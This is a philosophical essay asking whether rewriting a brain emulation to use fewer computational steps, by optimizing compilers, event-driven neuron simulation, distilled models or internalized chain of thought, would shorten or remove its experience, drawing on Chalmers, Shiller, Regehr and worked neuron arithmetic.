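# Does a more efficient algorithm shorten a digital mind's experience?

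## The same function with fewer steps, and what experienced time means

A computer can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding each number to a running total, which takes 99 additions. It can also use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which works because the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101 (1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on). The formula gives the same answer, 5,050, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. For the first million numbers, the running total needs 999,999 additions, while the formula still needs three operations. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the usual measure of efficiency as the number of basic operations a procedure performs for an input of a given length.

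Now suppose the program is a mind, such as an emulation, which reproduces a particular brain by simulating its parts. Whoever paid to run it would have good reason to rewrite it to do the same things with less computation. If the emulation had experiences, would the rewritten version experience as much time as the original?

Suppose an emulation has a headache for an hour, and a rewritten version behaves in exactly the same way with a tenth of the operations. The rewritten version's headache might also last an hour. It might last only six minutes, if the amount of experience is proportional to the amount of computation. Or there might be no headache, if the experience consisted in the steps that the programmers removed. In all three cases the rewritten mind would tell a doctor that its head had hurt for an hour, so we can't use its report to determine which is true.

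An emulation moved to a chip that is twice as fast finishes in half the time, but it still goes through the same steps in the same order. Rewriting the program to be more efficient changes the steps and reduces their number, even if the computer runs at its old speed.

An emulation advances in ticks, each of which updates the whole simulated state and may take many operations. Some rewrites of the program reduce the operations in each tick but keep the same number of ticks. Others skip ticks, so the simulated brain jumps from one state to a later one. This can eliminate many intermediate states, as the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 illustrates. Adding them one at a time produces running totals of 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 4,950 before reaching 5,050. The formula n(n+1)/2 goes through 101 and 10,100 to reach the same answer, without computing any of those running totals.

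### Function, algorithm and implementation

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe anything that processes information. The computational level describes the function, meaning which outputs follow from which inputs. Despite its name, this level doesn't specify how the computing happens. The algorithmic level describes the procedure that leads from input to output, and the implementation level describes the physical thing that carries out the procedure. In the opening example, the function is "given n, return the sum of the numbers up to n". The running total and the formula are two algorithms for it, and either one can run on a laptop or in a clerk's head.

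*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's levels to sort fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious. Roger Penrose's argument that human insight goes beyond anything computable belongs to the level of function. The claim that experience needs the right timing, or truly parallel processing, belongs to the level of the algorithm, and the claim that it needs a living body belongs to the level of implementation. The paper also grades the objections by strength, because some challenge the idea that computation settles whether a system is conscious but don't rule out conscious machines.

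A more efficient rewrite keeps the function and changes the algorithm, often on the same hardware. Penrose's argument therefore applies equally to both versions, since the rewritten program can compute whatever the original could. The dispute is mostly about the middle level, the algorithm. Campero and colleagues point out that people have understood "computational functionalism", the view that computational organization determines consciousness, in two ways. In the version they trace to Alan Turing, having a mind means computing certain functions. In the version they find in David Chalmers, Gualtiero Piccinini and others, the algorithm also matters. Their example is sorting a list. Bubble sort swaps neighbours until everything is in order, while merge sort splits the list and joins sorted pieces, and both produce the same list. A functionalist of the first kind has no reason to care which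 one a mind uses, but one of the second kind might.

The number of steps a calculation takes depends on what counts as one step. The formula needs three operations only on a machine that can multiply in a single step. A machine that can only add has to work out 100 × 101 by adding up a hundred 101s, which takes 99 additions, so the formula no longer saves any steps. The same is true of people. When working out 771 × 81, an example Šekrst and Skansi use, a child who knows her tables recalls 7 × 8 in one step, while a child who doesn't has to add up sevens to get 56.

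Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued, more radically, that which algorithm a physical object runs depends on how an observer interprets it. If they are right, there may be no fact about how many steps a mind takes, and a theory that ties experience to steps could not be applied. Campero and colleagues cite a reply from Chalmers and Piccinini, who think that causal relations can settle which algorithm a machine runs. On their view, a machine runs an algorithm only if its states are disposed to cause one another in the right pattern, including for inputs it never receives. Anyone who thinks that rewriting an algorithm could shorten an experience needs some answer of this kind.

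### Same outputs by another procedure

Cognitive scientists faced a version of this problem when they began writing programs to model human thought and had to decide what made a model correct. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, explains the terms they adopted. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and run it on the same architecture, meaning the same basic operations and ways of storing information. Weak equivalence is much easier to achieve, because infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function. In 1972, forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that kept running scores for fear, anger and mistrust. They told the two apart no better than chance, but that isn't enough to conclude that PARRY felt fear.

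A rewritten mind is designed to be weakly equivalent to the original, but it is not strongly equivalent. The question is whether preserving the original's experience requires strong equivalence or something between the two.

Psychologists can infer what procedure a person is using from what the person says and how long the task takes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit. One solver took twenty minutes and spoke 2,186 words. From the recording, Newell and Simon drew a chart of 238 states of knowledge, and a program with only 14 rules then reproduced 75 to 80 percent of it. Timing can also rule out a procedure. Chater and Oaksford consider a method of addition that repeatedly moves 1 from the second number to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million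 this way takes a million steps, but most people do the sum in under a second, so they must use a different method.

This evidence is mostly unhelpful for a rewritten emulation. If its function includes what it says, it will think aloud in the same 2,186 words as the original, whether or not it passes through the 238 states. Its owner can also slow its answers to match the original's timing. The evidence has limits even for humans. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a paper on how to test such models, concludes that research into mental procedures has to proceed together with research into the brain processes that carry them out. An emulation is easier to study in one respect, because anyone with access to the code can see which steps were removed, but this doesn't show whether the experience depended on them.

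### Kinds of time

"How long did it last?" can mean several things. Clock time is what a clock beside the computer shows. Simulated time is the time that passes inside the simulated world. In a farming game, for example, a whole day may pass while the player drinks a cup of coffee.

Felt duration is how long an experience feels. Ten minutes in a dentist's chair feel longer than ten minutes with an old friend. Judged duration is a belief about how long something lasted. A man who wakes from a nap may believe he slept for ten minutes when he slept for an hour. Felt and judged duration can differ in the same person. For example, a busy week abroad may feel short while it lasts but seem long in retrospect.

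None of these is by definition experienced duration, which is how much time a mind lives through. What determines experienced duration is disputed. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that felt duration may have no importance of its own for welfare, although welfare is where it may seem the most obvious candidate.

Suppose an emulation takes ten minutes of clock time to simulate an hour, and the rewritten version takes one minute because it performs a tenth of the operations. Simulated time is an hour for both, and so is judged duration, as far as anyone can tell from what they say. On a slower machine, the rewritten version could also take ten minutes while performing the same reduced number of operations. Anyone who thinks the rewritten mind lives through less therefore has to explain whether the loss comes from the shorter clock time or the missing steps.

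Clock time raises puzzles even when the algorithm stays the same. Campero and colleagues quote a question from their co-author Derek Shiller: if someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and leaves it for a thousand years, does the experience stretch over the gap, or does the subject feel nothing? The standard theory of digital computation measures a computation in steps, however long each one takes, which suggests that the pause makes no difference to the mind. The philosophers Ritchie and Klein want a richer theory, in which correct timing is part of performing certain computations. On such a theory, clock time could matter. Campero and colleagues think this would amend the usual definition of computational functionalism but keep its spirit.

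### What experience might depend on

The main views differ over what must stay the same for the experience to stay the same. Input-output functionalists hold that systems with the same function have the same experience, whatever happens between input and output. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a version in which laws of nature tie experience to the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Organizational functionalists hold that experience depends on the pattern of causes among a system's internal states. Pelczar calls this the mainstream position. It allows that a robot could behave just like a person but have no mind because its internal wiring is wrong. Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) identify experience with a physical system's intrinsic cause-effect structure, regardless of what the system computes. Campero and colleagues explain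 that an ordinary digital computer has very little of this structure at any level of description, even when it simulates something that has a lot. Defenders of biological views think that experience requires a living organism, or at least the processes found in one. Ned Block, for example, has warned against assuming that the electrochemical signalling in real brains is unimportant.

For the last two camps, the emulation on an ordinary computer probably had no headache, so a rewrite has nothing to shorten. Input-output functionalists should expect the whole headache to survive, but much depends on what they count as the function. Suppose the emulation sits with its eyes shut for an hour, thinking, and then gives an answer. A program that jumped straight to the answer would match it on that occasion but not in general, because the input-output properties Pelczar has in mind include how a brain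 would respond at each moment, and somebody might knock on the door in the fortieth minute. A shortcut can sometimes meet this requirement too. A user who interrupts the running total after forty numbers finds 820, and the formula gives 820 for n = 40 without computing the thirty-nine earlier sums.

The question is hardest for organizational functionalists. They need to say how much of the original's internal pattern a rewrite may remove, and whether losing some of it would make the experience shorter or merely different.

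### Something computed, or the computing itself

The LessWrong post *The conscious tape*, by Phil Goetz, describes a choice that many people who believe in conscious programs have avoided. Goetz starts from William Rapaport's distinction between the claim that cognition is computable, which Rapaport held, and the claim that cognition is computation. He applies this distinction to consciousness. If consciousness is something computed, then only the right output matters, and the algorithm that produces it does not. But one can write an output on a tape, and the tape would then be conscious while lying in a drawer, which is hard to believe.

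If consciousness is the process of computing, the steps matter and the tape is no longer a problem. Goetz finds this view satisfying but thinks it abandons computationalism, because two algorithms with the same outputs are equivalent in a computational analysis. He considers counting steps instead, but doubts that a program could become conscious by taking longer to run.

The first of these complaints looks weak. Computer scientists study algorithms as well as functions, and comparing 99 additions with three operations is plainly computational. Campero and colleagues treat concern for the algorithm as a refinement of computational functionalism. Goetz's doubt about running time is harder to answer. Padding an emulation with a million idle instructions per tick would surely not make its headache last longer. If extra steps do not automatically add experience, removing steps need not reduce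 it, so a defender of the process view has to say which steps contribute to experience.

One reader of the post raised an extreme case. If a machine has no inputs and runs by fixed rules, its starting state and the number N are enough to specify its state at step N. The reader asked whether it would then be enough to increment a counter and declare that the machine is running. The counter takes one operation per step and in a sense encodes everything, but anyone who wanted to know what state the machine was in would still have to run it.

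The essayist Tomasik writes in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that he cares whether a system actually runs through the algorithm, so he thinks a giant lookup table, which stores an answer to every possible input, is probably not conscious. But he gives some steps less weight than others. He would be almost indifferent if engineers replaced the brain's pattern-recognizing circuits with a quite different kind of classifier, or with memoization (storing a result once and reading it back later), provided that those circuits were far from the "core" of conscious processing. He concedes that the core has no sharp boundary. On his view, then, programmers could rewrite much of an emulation with little or no effect on its experience, but they would have no clear way to tell when they had changed too much.

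## A brain emulation rewritten by an optimizing compiler

Programmers seldom need to do this sort of rewriting by hand. They write in a language that people can read, such as C, and a compiler translates the program into a particular processor's basic instructions. An optimizing compiler also shortens or removes steps. As a result, much of the software on an ordinary laptop does less work than its source code specifies. If anyone ever runs a brain emulation, a compiler will probably have optimized it first.

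One common transformation, constant folding, does arithmetic before the program runs. If a program multiplies 24 × 60 × 60 to get the number of seconds in a day, the compiler puts 86,400 into the code, and the running program never holds the intermediate value 1,440. Common-subexpression elimination applies when a program calculates the same quantity in two places. The compiled program calculates it once and uses the result in both places, so only the repeat calculation is lost. Dead-code elimination removes calculations whose results are never used, so the running program no longer produces those results.

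A compiler can also replace a loop with a formula. Clang, a widely used C compiler, does this to a loop that adds up the whole numbers up to n. The compiled program may therefore produce the final sum without computing the running totals that the programmer wrote into the loop.

Programmers can see these losses with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its variables. With optimized code, the debugger often displays "optimized out" instead of a variable's value, because that value no longer exists anywhere in the machine.

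### One simulated neuron

A simple model of a neuron tracks the voltage v across its membrane. The voltage leaks back towards a resting value r, while an incoming current I pushes it up. On every tick, the emulation computes a new voltage v′ from the old one:

v′ = v + dt(−(v − r)/τ + I/C)

Here dt is the simulated time per tick, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much a given current changes the voltage. The update takes seven operations: a subtraction, a change of sign, two divisions, an addition, a multiplication by dt and a final addition.

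Only v and I change from tick to tick. Multiplying out the brackets gives a shorter formula:

v′ = av + bI + c, where a = 1 − dt/τ, b = dt/C and c = r × dt/τ

The program can compute a, b and c before the first tick. This takes four operations because a and c both use dt/τ. After that, each tick needs only two multiplications and two additions.

Suppose the neuron rests at −70 millivolts and is now at −60, with a τ of 10 milliseconds, a tick of half a millisecond, a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a current of 600 picoamperes. The original program computes 10, −10, −1, 3, 2 and 1, and then the new voltage, −59. The rewritten program, with a = 0.95, b = 0.0025 and c = −3.5, computes −57, 1.5 and −55.5, and then −59. The only value both programs compute is −59. The rewritten program never computes the 10, which was the neuron's distance above rest, or the −1, which was the rate at which its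 voltage was leaking away.

An hour of simulated time contains 7.2 million of these ticks, and the neuron's voltage at the end of each tick is the same in both versions. If experienced duration were proportional to the number of operations, the rewrite would cut the hour to four sevenths of an hour, or about 34 minutes. Many processors can also multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. The rewritten update takes two instructions on such a chip, so counting instructions instead would cut the hour to about 17 minutes. Anyone who measures experience by counting operations has to explain why changing the sign of one number on every tick made the headache eight and a half minutes longer.

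The two versions can differ slightly because computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, and regrouping a calculation can change how the result is rounded. Most C compilers therefore don't regroup such arithmetic unless the programmer permits it. These small differences could grow. If a neuron is about to fire, a change in the last digit might make it fire one time step earlier, and after a simulated week the two emulations might be saying different things.

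Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a reason not to worry about small numerical differences. Brains contain background noise, so it is implausible that their proper functioning depends on the tenth decimal place of anything. A simulation might not do exactly what the brain did on a given occasion, but it would do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. The original emulation was already an approximation, and by that standard the rewritten one is about as good.

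### What a compiler has to preserve

The C and C++ standards let a compiler produce any code whose observable behaviour is the same as if the machine had carried out the program's instructions as written. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. Observable behaviour consists mainly of what the program writes to files and its exchanges with users and devices. It excludes the program's running time and its internal values, except those of variables that the programmer specially marks.

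CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof of a similar guarantee, called semantic preservation. If the source program is free of certain errors, the compiled program's inputs and outputs are always ones the source program allows. The proof doesn't require the compiled program to keep the source program's intermediate values.

For an emulation connected to a body or a screen, this standard protects much of the brain's activity. Almost anything in a brain can influence later behaviour, since even a passing thought might come up in conversation years afterwards. So a compiler could rarely establish that a neuron's state affects no output.

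There are exceptions, though. Suppose the program will stop at noon without saving anything, and a flash of light reaches the emulation's simulated eyes a twentieth of a second earlier. The flash can't affect what the emulation says or does in the time that remains, so a powerful enough compiler could delete the processing of the flash as dead code.

Suppose the emulation spends an hour dreaming with no output connected, and the program then discards its state. The dream doesn't affect the program's output, so the compiler may delete all of it. Something similar happens when programmers write a speed test and forget to use the result of the calculation they are timing. The compiler removes the calculation, and the measured time is close to zero.

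If the emulation has experiences, its dream was presumably one of them, so a compiler can be correct and still remove an experience. Even Pelczar's input-output functionalism would count the deletion as a loss, because a deleted program would not respond to anything, but the as-if rule requires a compiler to preserve only the outputs the program can actually produce.

### Whether the simulated person could notice

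The computer scientist John Regehr considers such optimizations in a blog post, *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*. He starts with a simulator that stores the state of a world explicitly and applies its rules to every part at every step. If the simulated world contains a self-aware being, he thinks running it this way is clearly enough to bring the being to life. A compiler might then combine some rules, or skip them in a large region where all the cells are empty. Regehr argues that the being couldn't feel or notice the change, because a correct compiler doesn't affect the computation. He adds that "affect" needs a definition, which is usually a list of externally visible behaviours.

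This argument is convincing about whether the emulation would notice a change. If it reported after compilation that its headaches had become shorter, the compiler would have a bug. The neuron rewrite also rules out noticing without reporting it, since every neuron has the voltage it would have had anyway. One of Regehr's readers gives another reason, based on Douglas Hofstadter's view that a conscious system maintains models of itself. Those models run on the underlying code but don't represent it, so the emulation's model of itself would include its headache and its plans for dinner, but not the number of multiplications in a tick.

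However, an emulation whose headache had shrunk from an hour to 34 minutes wouldn't notice anything either. The argument that nothing has changed because the emulation can't notice a change depends on the premise that people can notice any large change in their experience. This is plausible for colours, because someone looking at a red apple would surely notice if it turned blue, but less plausible for duration, which people often misjudge by a wide margin.

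Regehr also describes an optimization that might add experience. Time Warp splits a simulation among many processors without making them wait for one another. If a processor has run ahead and receives a message that should have affected an earlier moment, the program returns to that moment and recomputes from there. The final result is always the same as it would be without Time Warp, but a badly timed return might make a simulated person suffer a painful injury twice and remember it only once. If experience depends on what the machine actually computes, a program that finishes sooner could contain more pain.

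More drastic methods, such as HashLife, skip many steps at once, and Regehr can't find a natural stopping point between them and jumping straight to the end of the simulated world. He suspects that something is wrong with the idea of simulating self-aware beings and lists six possible explanations. One is that we lack compilers that treat self-awareness as a side effect, which is something a program does besides computing a value, such as printing a page. Compilers must preserve side effects when they optimize a program.

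Regehr doesn't accept this explanation. He prefers physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every world describable by mathematics already exists. On that view, running a simulation doesn't affect what the beings in it experience, so optimizing it couldn't shorten their experience. A reader objects that this doesn't answer the question, because even if every possible painful punch exists somewhere in the multiverse, that doesn't settle whether a particular punch hurt you.

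The technical part of the compiler proposal would be fairly easy, because C already lets programmers mark a variable as "volatile", which requires the compiler to keep every read and write of it. Marking each neuron's voltage this way would preserve all 7.2 million values an hour, while leaving the compiler free to change the arithmetic between them. But without a theory of what experience depends on, programmers couldn't decide whether marking the voltages was enough or whether they should also mark the 10 and the −1.

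### How much of the organization must survive

David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. A specification of functional organization includes the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which the next states and the outputs depend on the previous states and the inputs. What the components are made of doesn't matter. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin might share your organization without sharing your experiences.

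Chalmers supports the principle with thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Mogensen clarifies in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle concerns what the actual laws of nature allow. It would still hold if those laws allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organization.

Whether a compiler keeps a system's organization depends on the grain at which that organization is described. Chalmers considers a grain fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, and a coarser one might do. By this test the neuron rewrite keeps the organization, because the components are still neurons, their states are still voltages, and each new voltage depends on the old voltages and the inputs as it did before. The change of sign happens below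 the level of neurons. In his 2012 paper, Chalmers discusses a similar choice, whether a machine that writes a symbol and then moves its head has made one transition or two. He thinks little depends on the answer.

At a finer grain, the rewrite loses the separate calculation of the leak, which stands for the flow of ions through channels in the membrane. The rewritten program combines the leak with the old voltage in the term av. If ion channels were among the components that mattered, the two programs would have different organizations. That wouldn't show that they had different experiences, because the principle only makes shared organization sufficient for shared experience. Chalmers notes that the principle doesn't apply to a replacement that fails to duplicate the original's organization.

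A compiler could also merge two components into one. Suppose two simulated neurons have the same constants and starting voltage, and always receive the same inputs. Common-subexpression elimination could then calculate one voltage and use it for both. The emulation would still say and do the same things in any surroundings. But on Chalmers's account of what it takes to implement a computation, it is natural to require a distinct physical region for each component. The rewritten emulation therefore lacks a component if each neuron counts as one, but not if the pair counts as a single component.

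Chalmers doesn't explain how to choose between these grains when they lead to different answers. Any finite system with many parts has an equivalent with the same inputs and outputs but a single undivided state. He doubts that the right behaviour is enough for a mind, so he can't accept every description that fixes behaviour. The principle clearly settles the case of the neuron formula, but it becomes less helpful as a compiler merges more of the brain.

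In a brain, each neuron does its own job, whereas a computer may use one processor for all of them. Chalmers imagines little demons replacing neurons one at a time, then taking over their neighbours' work until a single demon updates a set of marks on paper for the entire brain. He thinks the experience would survive and would belong to the whole system rather than to the demon, because there is still a mark for each neuron and the marks still depend on one another as the neurons did. On this view, a compiler could assign the work to even a single processor, provided that it keeps the marks and the way they depend on one another.

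Even if the organization survives, Chalmers's argument may not settle how long an experience lasts. He admits that it doesn't directly cover systems that run at very different speeds, because a circuit from one wouldn't work properly inside the other. We can slow the faster system down before comparing them, which leaves open only the possibility that speed itself alters experience. Chalmers finds it arbitrary that a change of speed should turn red into blue when nothing else could. It would be less arbitrary for speed to affect how long an experience lasts. But if we run the rewritten emulation slowly enough that each tick takes as much clock time as it did before, both the organization and the speed are the same, and Chalmers has no reason to think that the headache is any shorter. So if the faster version does experience less, that is because it runs faster, not because the compiler removed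 some of the arithmetic.

### The right organization in the wrong machine

All of this assumes that a computer running the emulation has the brain's organization. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalism alone doesn't imply that digital computers could be conscious if they ran the right programs. Derek Shiller argues in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023) that a computer might implement the right organization in the wrong way.

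Shiller describes an organization as a set of claims about unnamed parts. One claim might be that input C moves part A from state X to state U whenever part B is in state Y. On the usual view, a system has the organization if some way of dividing it into parts and states makes all the claims true. Shiller thinks this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose a publisher issues an atlas of one brain every year, showing the state of every neuron. To prepare each edition, the editors take last year's volumes from the library and work out what each neuron would do next. Over the decades, the books go through the same states as a brain, and their contents depend on one another in the same pattern, but few people would conclude that the library feels anything.

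Shiller thinks the problem is that the parts lack integrity, meaning some unity of their own apart from the roles they play. He proposes seven requirements for integrity, and an ordinary computer has trouble with each of them. One is causal integration. Neurons stimulate each other directly, but a stored voltage does nothing until a processor reads it and writes a new one. Another is continuity. A person keeps largely the same neurons for life, whereas a program's data may move to different memory cells between or even during runs. A third is order, meaning that similar states should have a similar physical form. Programmers often store a list that is mostly zeros by recording only the positions and values of the other entries, and Shiller expects efforts to improve efficiency to produce more irregularities like this.

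Shiller imagines a brain transducer to support the first two requirements. This machine dismantles a frozen brain and builds a new frozen brain from fresh atoms, in the state the old one would have reached a moment later. It then repeats the process with each new brain. The sequence of states matches that of a person having a conscious experience, but Shiller's intuition is that nobody is having it. A program that reads old activity levels and writes new ones elsewhere in memory works similarly.

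If consciousness requires causal integration, the emulation had no headache even before the compiler rewrote it. If consciousness requires continuity, the rewritten emulation might lose its headache even though every voltage was the same on every tick. This is because unoptimized code usually keeps a variable at one address while a function runs, whereas optimized code may move it among the small storage slots inside the processor. Shiller's requirements mainly concern whether a system is conscious at all, so they give no reason to expect the headache to last 34 minutes instead of an hour.

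Shiller also considers using such effects deliberately. Engineers could encrypt the numbers in the parts of an emulation that process pain, which would make their physical form disorderly without changing the algorithm. He suggests this might make the emulation less likely to feel pain, while its behaviour stayed the same.

A functionalist can reply that the atlas and the transducer are just strange-looking minds. Chalmers's lone demon already violates causal integration, since the marks on paper do nothing by themselves, but Chalmers argues that the odd arrangement shouldn't hide the real causal organization in it. He adds that the circuits and voltages in a computer act on each other much as neurons do. When Shiller summarized his work on a forum, one commenter said that all the examples seemed conscious to him and asked for an argument that didn't rest on their weirdness.

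In response, Shiller pointed to another of his examples, a grid of numbered mirrors facing a second mirror. As light bounces back and forth, each cell comes to reflect the history of the whole grid, and the grid becomes complex enough for someone to read almost any organization into it. Anyone who thinks the grid is conscious should probably think everything is. Philosophers have proposed rules to explain why rocks and walls don't count as minds, and Shiller thinks some plausible versions of those rules would exclude today's computers too. But he concedes that there is little evidence besides intuition. He is ambivalent about most of his seven requirements, and *Functionalism, integrity, and digital consciousness* (2024), the published version of the work, defends three.

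Continuity looks like one of the weaker candidates. Shiller notes that engineers could satisfy it by reserving fixed physical addresses for an emulation's data. The program could perform the same operations on the same numbers, with only their storage location changed. If continuity were necessary for experience, changing a setting in the memory manager could make the emulation start to feel a headache that it had already been complaining about just as much. Causal integration is harder to dismiss in this way because no setting on an ordinary computer provides it. It would require different hardware, perhaps similar to Intel's Loihi chip, which stores the strengths of a network's connections where it uses them.

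## A simulation that skips moments or is compressed into a smaller model

A compiler that simplifies a neuron's arithmetic doesn't remove any of the simulation's time steps. In Anthony Aguirre's story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn finds a more drastic way to save computation. It wants a man to suffer repeatedly, and it believes that a thing's computational equivalent is as good as the thing itself. So it simulates the man and his surroundings down to their quantum state, adds some pain, and advances the simulation in small time steps.

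This is exhausting, so the djinn looks for a shortcut. Any quantum state is a sum of states of definite energy, each multiplied by a complex number, and each of these numbers rotates at a constant rate as time passes. Constant rotation is easy to predict. The minute hand of a clock turns 6 degrees a minute, so in 1,000 minutes it turns 6,000 degrees, which is sixteen full circles and another 240 degrees. If it starts at twelve, it ends at eight. The djinn first has to work out the energy states, which takes an enormous calculation, but after that it can find the man's state at any moment without computing the moments before it.

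Then the djinn worries that if it computes only a tenth of the moments, the man might suffer only a tenth as much. It could even compute a single moment in which he remembers having suffered. But it doubts that anyone could experience anything in a single moment, and it can't say how many moments would be enough.

### Jumping ahead in a neuron

The same trick works on the simulated neuron whose update a compiler shortened to v′ = av + bI + c. Suppose the current I is constant and the voltage stays below the threshold at which the neuron fires. There is then one voltage, v*, that the update leaves unchanged, and every tick multiplies the neuron's distance from v* by a. After n ticks the voltage is

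vₙ = v* + aⁿ(v₀ − v*)

With a current of 300 picoamperes and the other constants as before, v* is −55 millivolts. A neuron that starts at −60 millivolts is 5 millivolts away. Ten ticks reduce the distance to about 3 millivolts, and 1,000 ticks, or half a second of simulated time, make it too small to affect the stored voltage. At four operations a tick, the original program needs 4,000 operations for those 1,000 ticks. Once v* is known, the formula needs 17 operations, including 14 multiplications to calculate a¹⁰⁰⁰ by repeated squaring, and it doesn't calculate the 999 voltages in between.

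A current of 600 picoamperes moves v* to −40. If the neuron fires at −50, its voltage will now reach that threshold on the way to v*. Solving the formula for time instead of voltage shows that it fires a little under 7 milliseconds after the start.

Event-driven simulation applies this to whole networks. The program works out which neuron will fire next, jumps to that moment, updates the neurons that receive the signal and resets the one that fired. The conventional version also updates every other neuron at each jump. In *SparseProp*, Engelken (2023) avoids this by rescaling the voltages so that every neuron approaches its threshold at a constant speed. The program can then shift the threshold instead of updating every neuron's voltage. With a million neurons and 100 connections per neuron, simulating 100 seconds this way takes less than an hour of processor time. Engelken estimates that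 the conventional event-driven method would take more than three years.

The neurons in Engelken's benchmark fired about once a second, so each received about 100 signals a second. The program therefore had to update each neuron about 101 times a second, compared with 2,000 times in a simulation with half-millisecond ticks. If experience were proportional to the number of computed moments, an hour's headache would shrink to about three minutes. Yet skipping these moments makes the simulation more accurate, because a program that runs in ticks makes errors that depend on the tick's length, while the precision of Engelken's method is limited only by the computer's rounding.

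### Where the shortcuts run out

Engelken's method needs a formula for each neuron's voltage between signals, so it can't be used with conductance-based models, in which the voltage affects how readily ions flow through the membrane. It also can't yet handle dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) or slow synapses. An emulation of a particular person's brain would probably need at least some of these features.

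Even with simple neurons, the program only jumps from one spike to the next. To jump from breakfast to lunch, it would need a formula that accounted for billions of spikes, each affected by the firing of other neurons.

In *Computational Complexity in Physics*, Moore (2018) compares systems that have such formulas with systems that don't. With a formula, the work of predicting a system's state at a given time grows only with the number of digits in that time. For a chaotic system, the work grows at least in proportion to the time. Computer scientists have stronger results for a few systems, including some models of gases and of three-dimensional sandpiles. Nobody can avoid simulating these step by step unless P = NC, which most researchers doubt because it would mean that enough processors working together could dramatically speed up the solution of any problem that one processor can feasibly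 solve.

The proofs work by building logic circuits inside the system, so that predicting the system would mean predicting a computer. Moore finds it hard to believe that there is a shortcut for predicting flowing water, but nobody can rule one out this way without knowing how to build a computer out of eddies. Model neurons can form logic circuits, so there is probably no general shortcut for networks of them.

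Moore notes that these results concern the worst case, so shortcuts may still exist in particular cases. A brain in dreamless sleep, for example, might be easier to predict than one doing algebra. The results also don't rule out modest savings, such as computing every tenth state with a somewhat larger calculation. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) cautions that not knowing a general shortcut doesn't mean none exists.

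### Replacing a circuit with a smaller model

Engineers could also reduce the computation an emulation needs by simplifying its parts. This compression is lossless if each simplified part gives the same output as the original for every input. The compiler's shortened neuron update does this, apart from rounding.

Compressing a whole circuit of neurons usually involves some approximation. Engineers can record a detailed model's outputs for many inputs and train a smaller network to reproduce them, a method known in machine learning as distillation.

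Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained artificial networks to stand in for detailed models of single neurons. *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model* reports a hundredfold speed-up for 1,000 such neurons. The fastest model had a typical error of 4.81 millivolts, which is within the variation that experimenters see in real cells. It predicted the voltage in every compartment of the neuron but did not calculate the ionic currents that produce that voltage. The paper also cites earlier work suggesting a speed-up of 100,000 times for models that predict only the voltage of the cell body, not the voltages in the dendrites.

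None of the paper's distilled models could predict when the neuron would fire, and the paper concludes that they aren't well suited to networks whose neurons feed back on one another. An emulation built from them might soon behave quite differently from the original, and a change in its experience would then be unsurprising. So testing whether the algorithm matters by itself would require a much better approximation.

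### A network that stops writing down its working

Language models offer a cleaner example because they often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught a small model, GPT-2 Small, to multiply nine-digit numbers using 246 tokens (short pieces of text) of working. They then kept training it while gradually deleting the working, starting from the beginning, until it wrote only the answer. It still got 99 percent right, compared with 100 percent before, and was 11 times faster. The same training reduced accuracy much more on school word problems, where a larger model, Mistral 7B, solved 68 percent with written working but only 51 percent without it.

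In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues investigated where the working goes. They used the same method to train a tiny network on four-digit multiplication, and it got every answer right, while an identical network that never saw any working got less than 1 percent right.

To find the hundreds digit of 1,234 × 5,678, one can add 4 × 6, 3 × 7 and 2 × 8 to get 61, then add the 5 carried from the tens column. The total is 66, so the digit is 6 and another 6 carries over. Bai and colleagues could estimate column totals like this 66 much more accurately from the successful network's internal activity than from the other network's. They also found that the successful network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products, and that its second layer retrieves the ones needed.

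In the written working, the network multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, starting with 1,234 × 8 = 9,872, and kept a running sum of the results. That working didn't include the column totals. So the network still used intermediate steps to get from question to answer, but it wasn't just going through its old working silently.

Finding a value inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes such findings as evidence that the information is present in an easily accessible form. Bai and colleagues trained a network to predict column totals, and it learned to multiply without ever seeing written working, which is some further evidence that these totals matter.

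In other cases, the network may still compute every intermediate value. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a network has to multiply the numbers at certain secret positions in a row of 1s and −1s. With sixteen secret positions, it can multiply them in pairs to get eight products, then four, two and one. A network that writes out its working produces these fifteen values one after another. The paper proves that a simplified network can learn to do each round of multiplication in a single layer, so it computes all fifteen values in four layers and writes down only the last.

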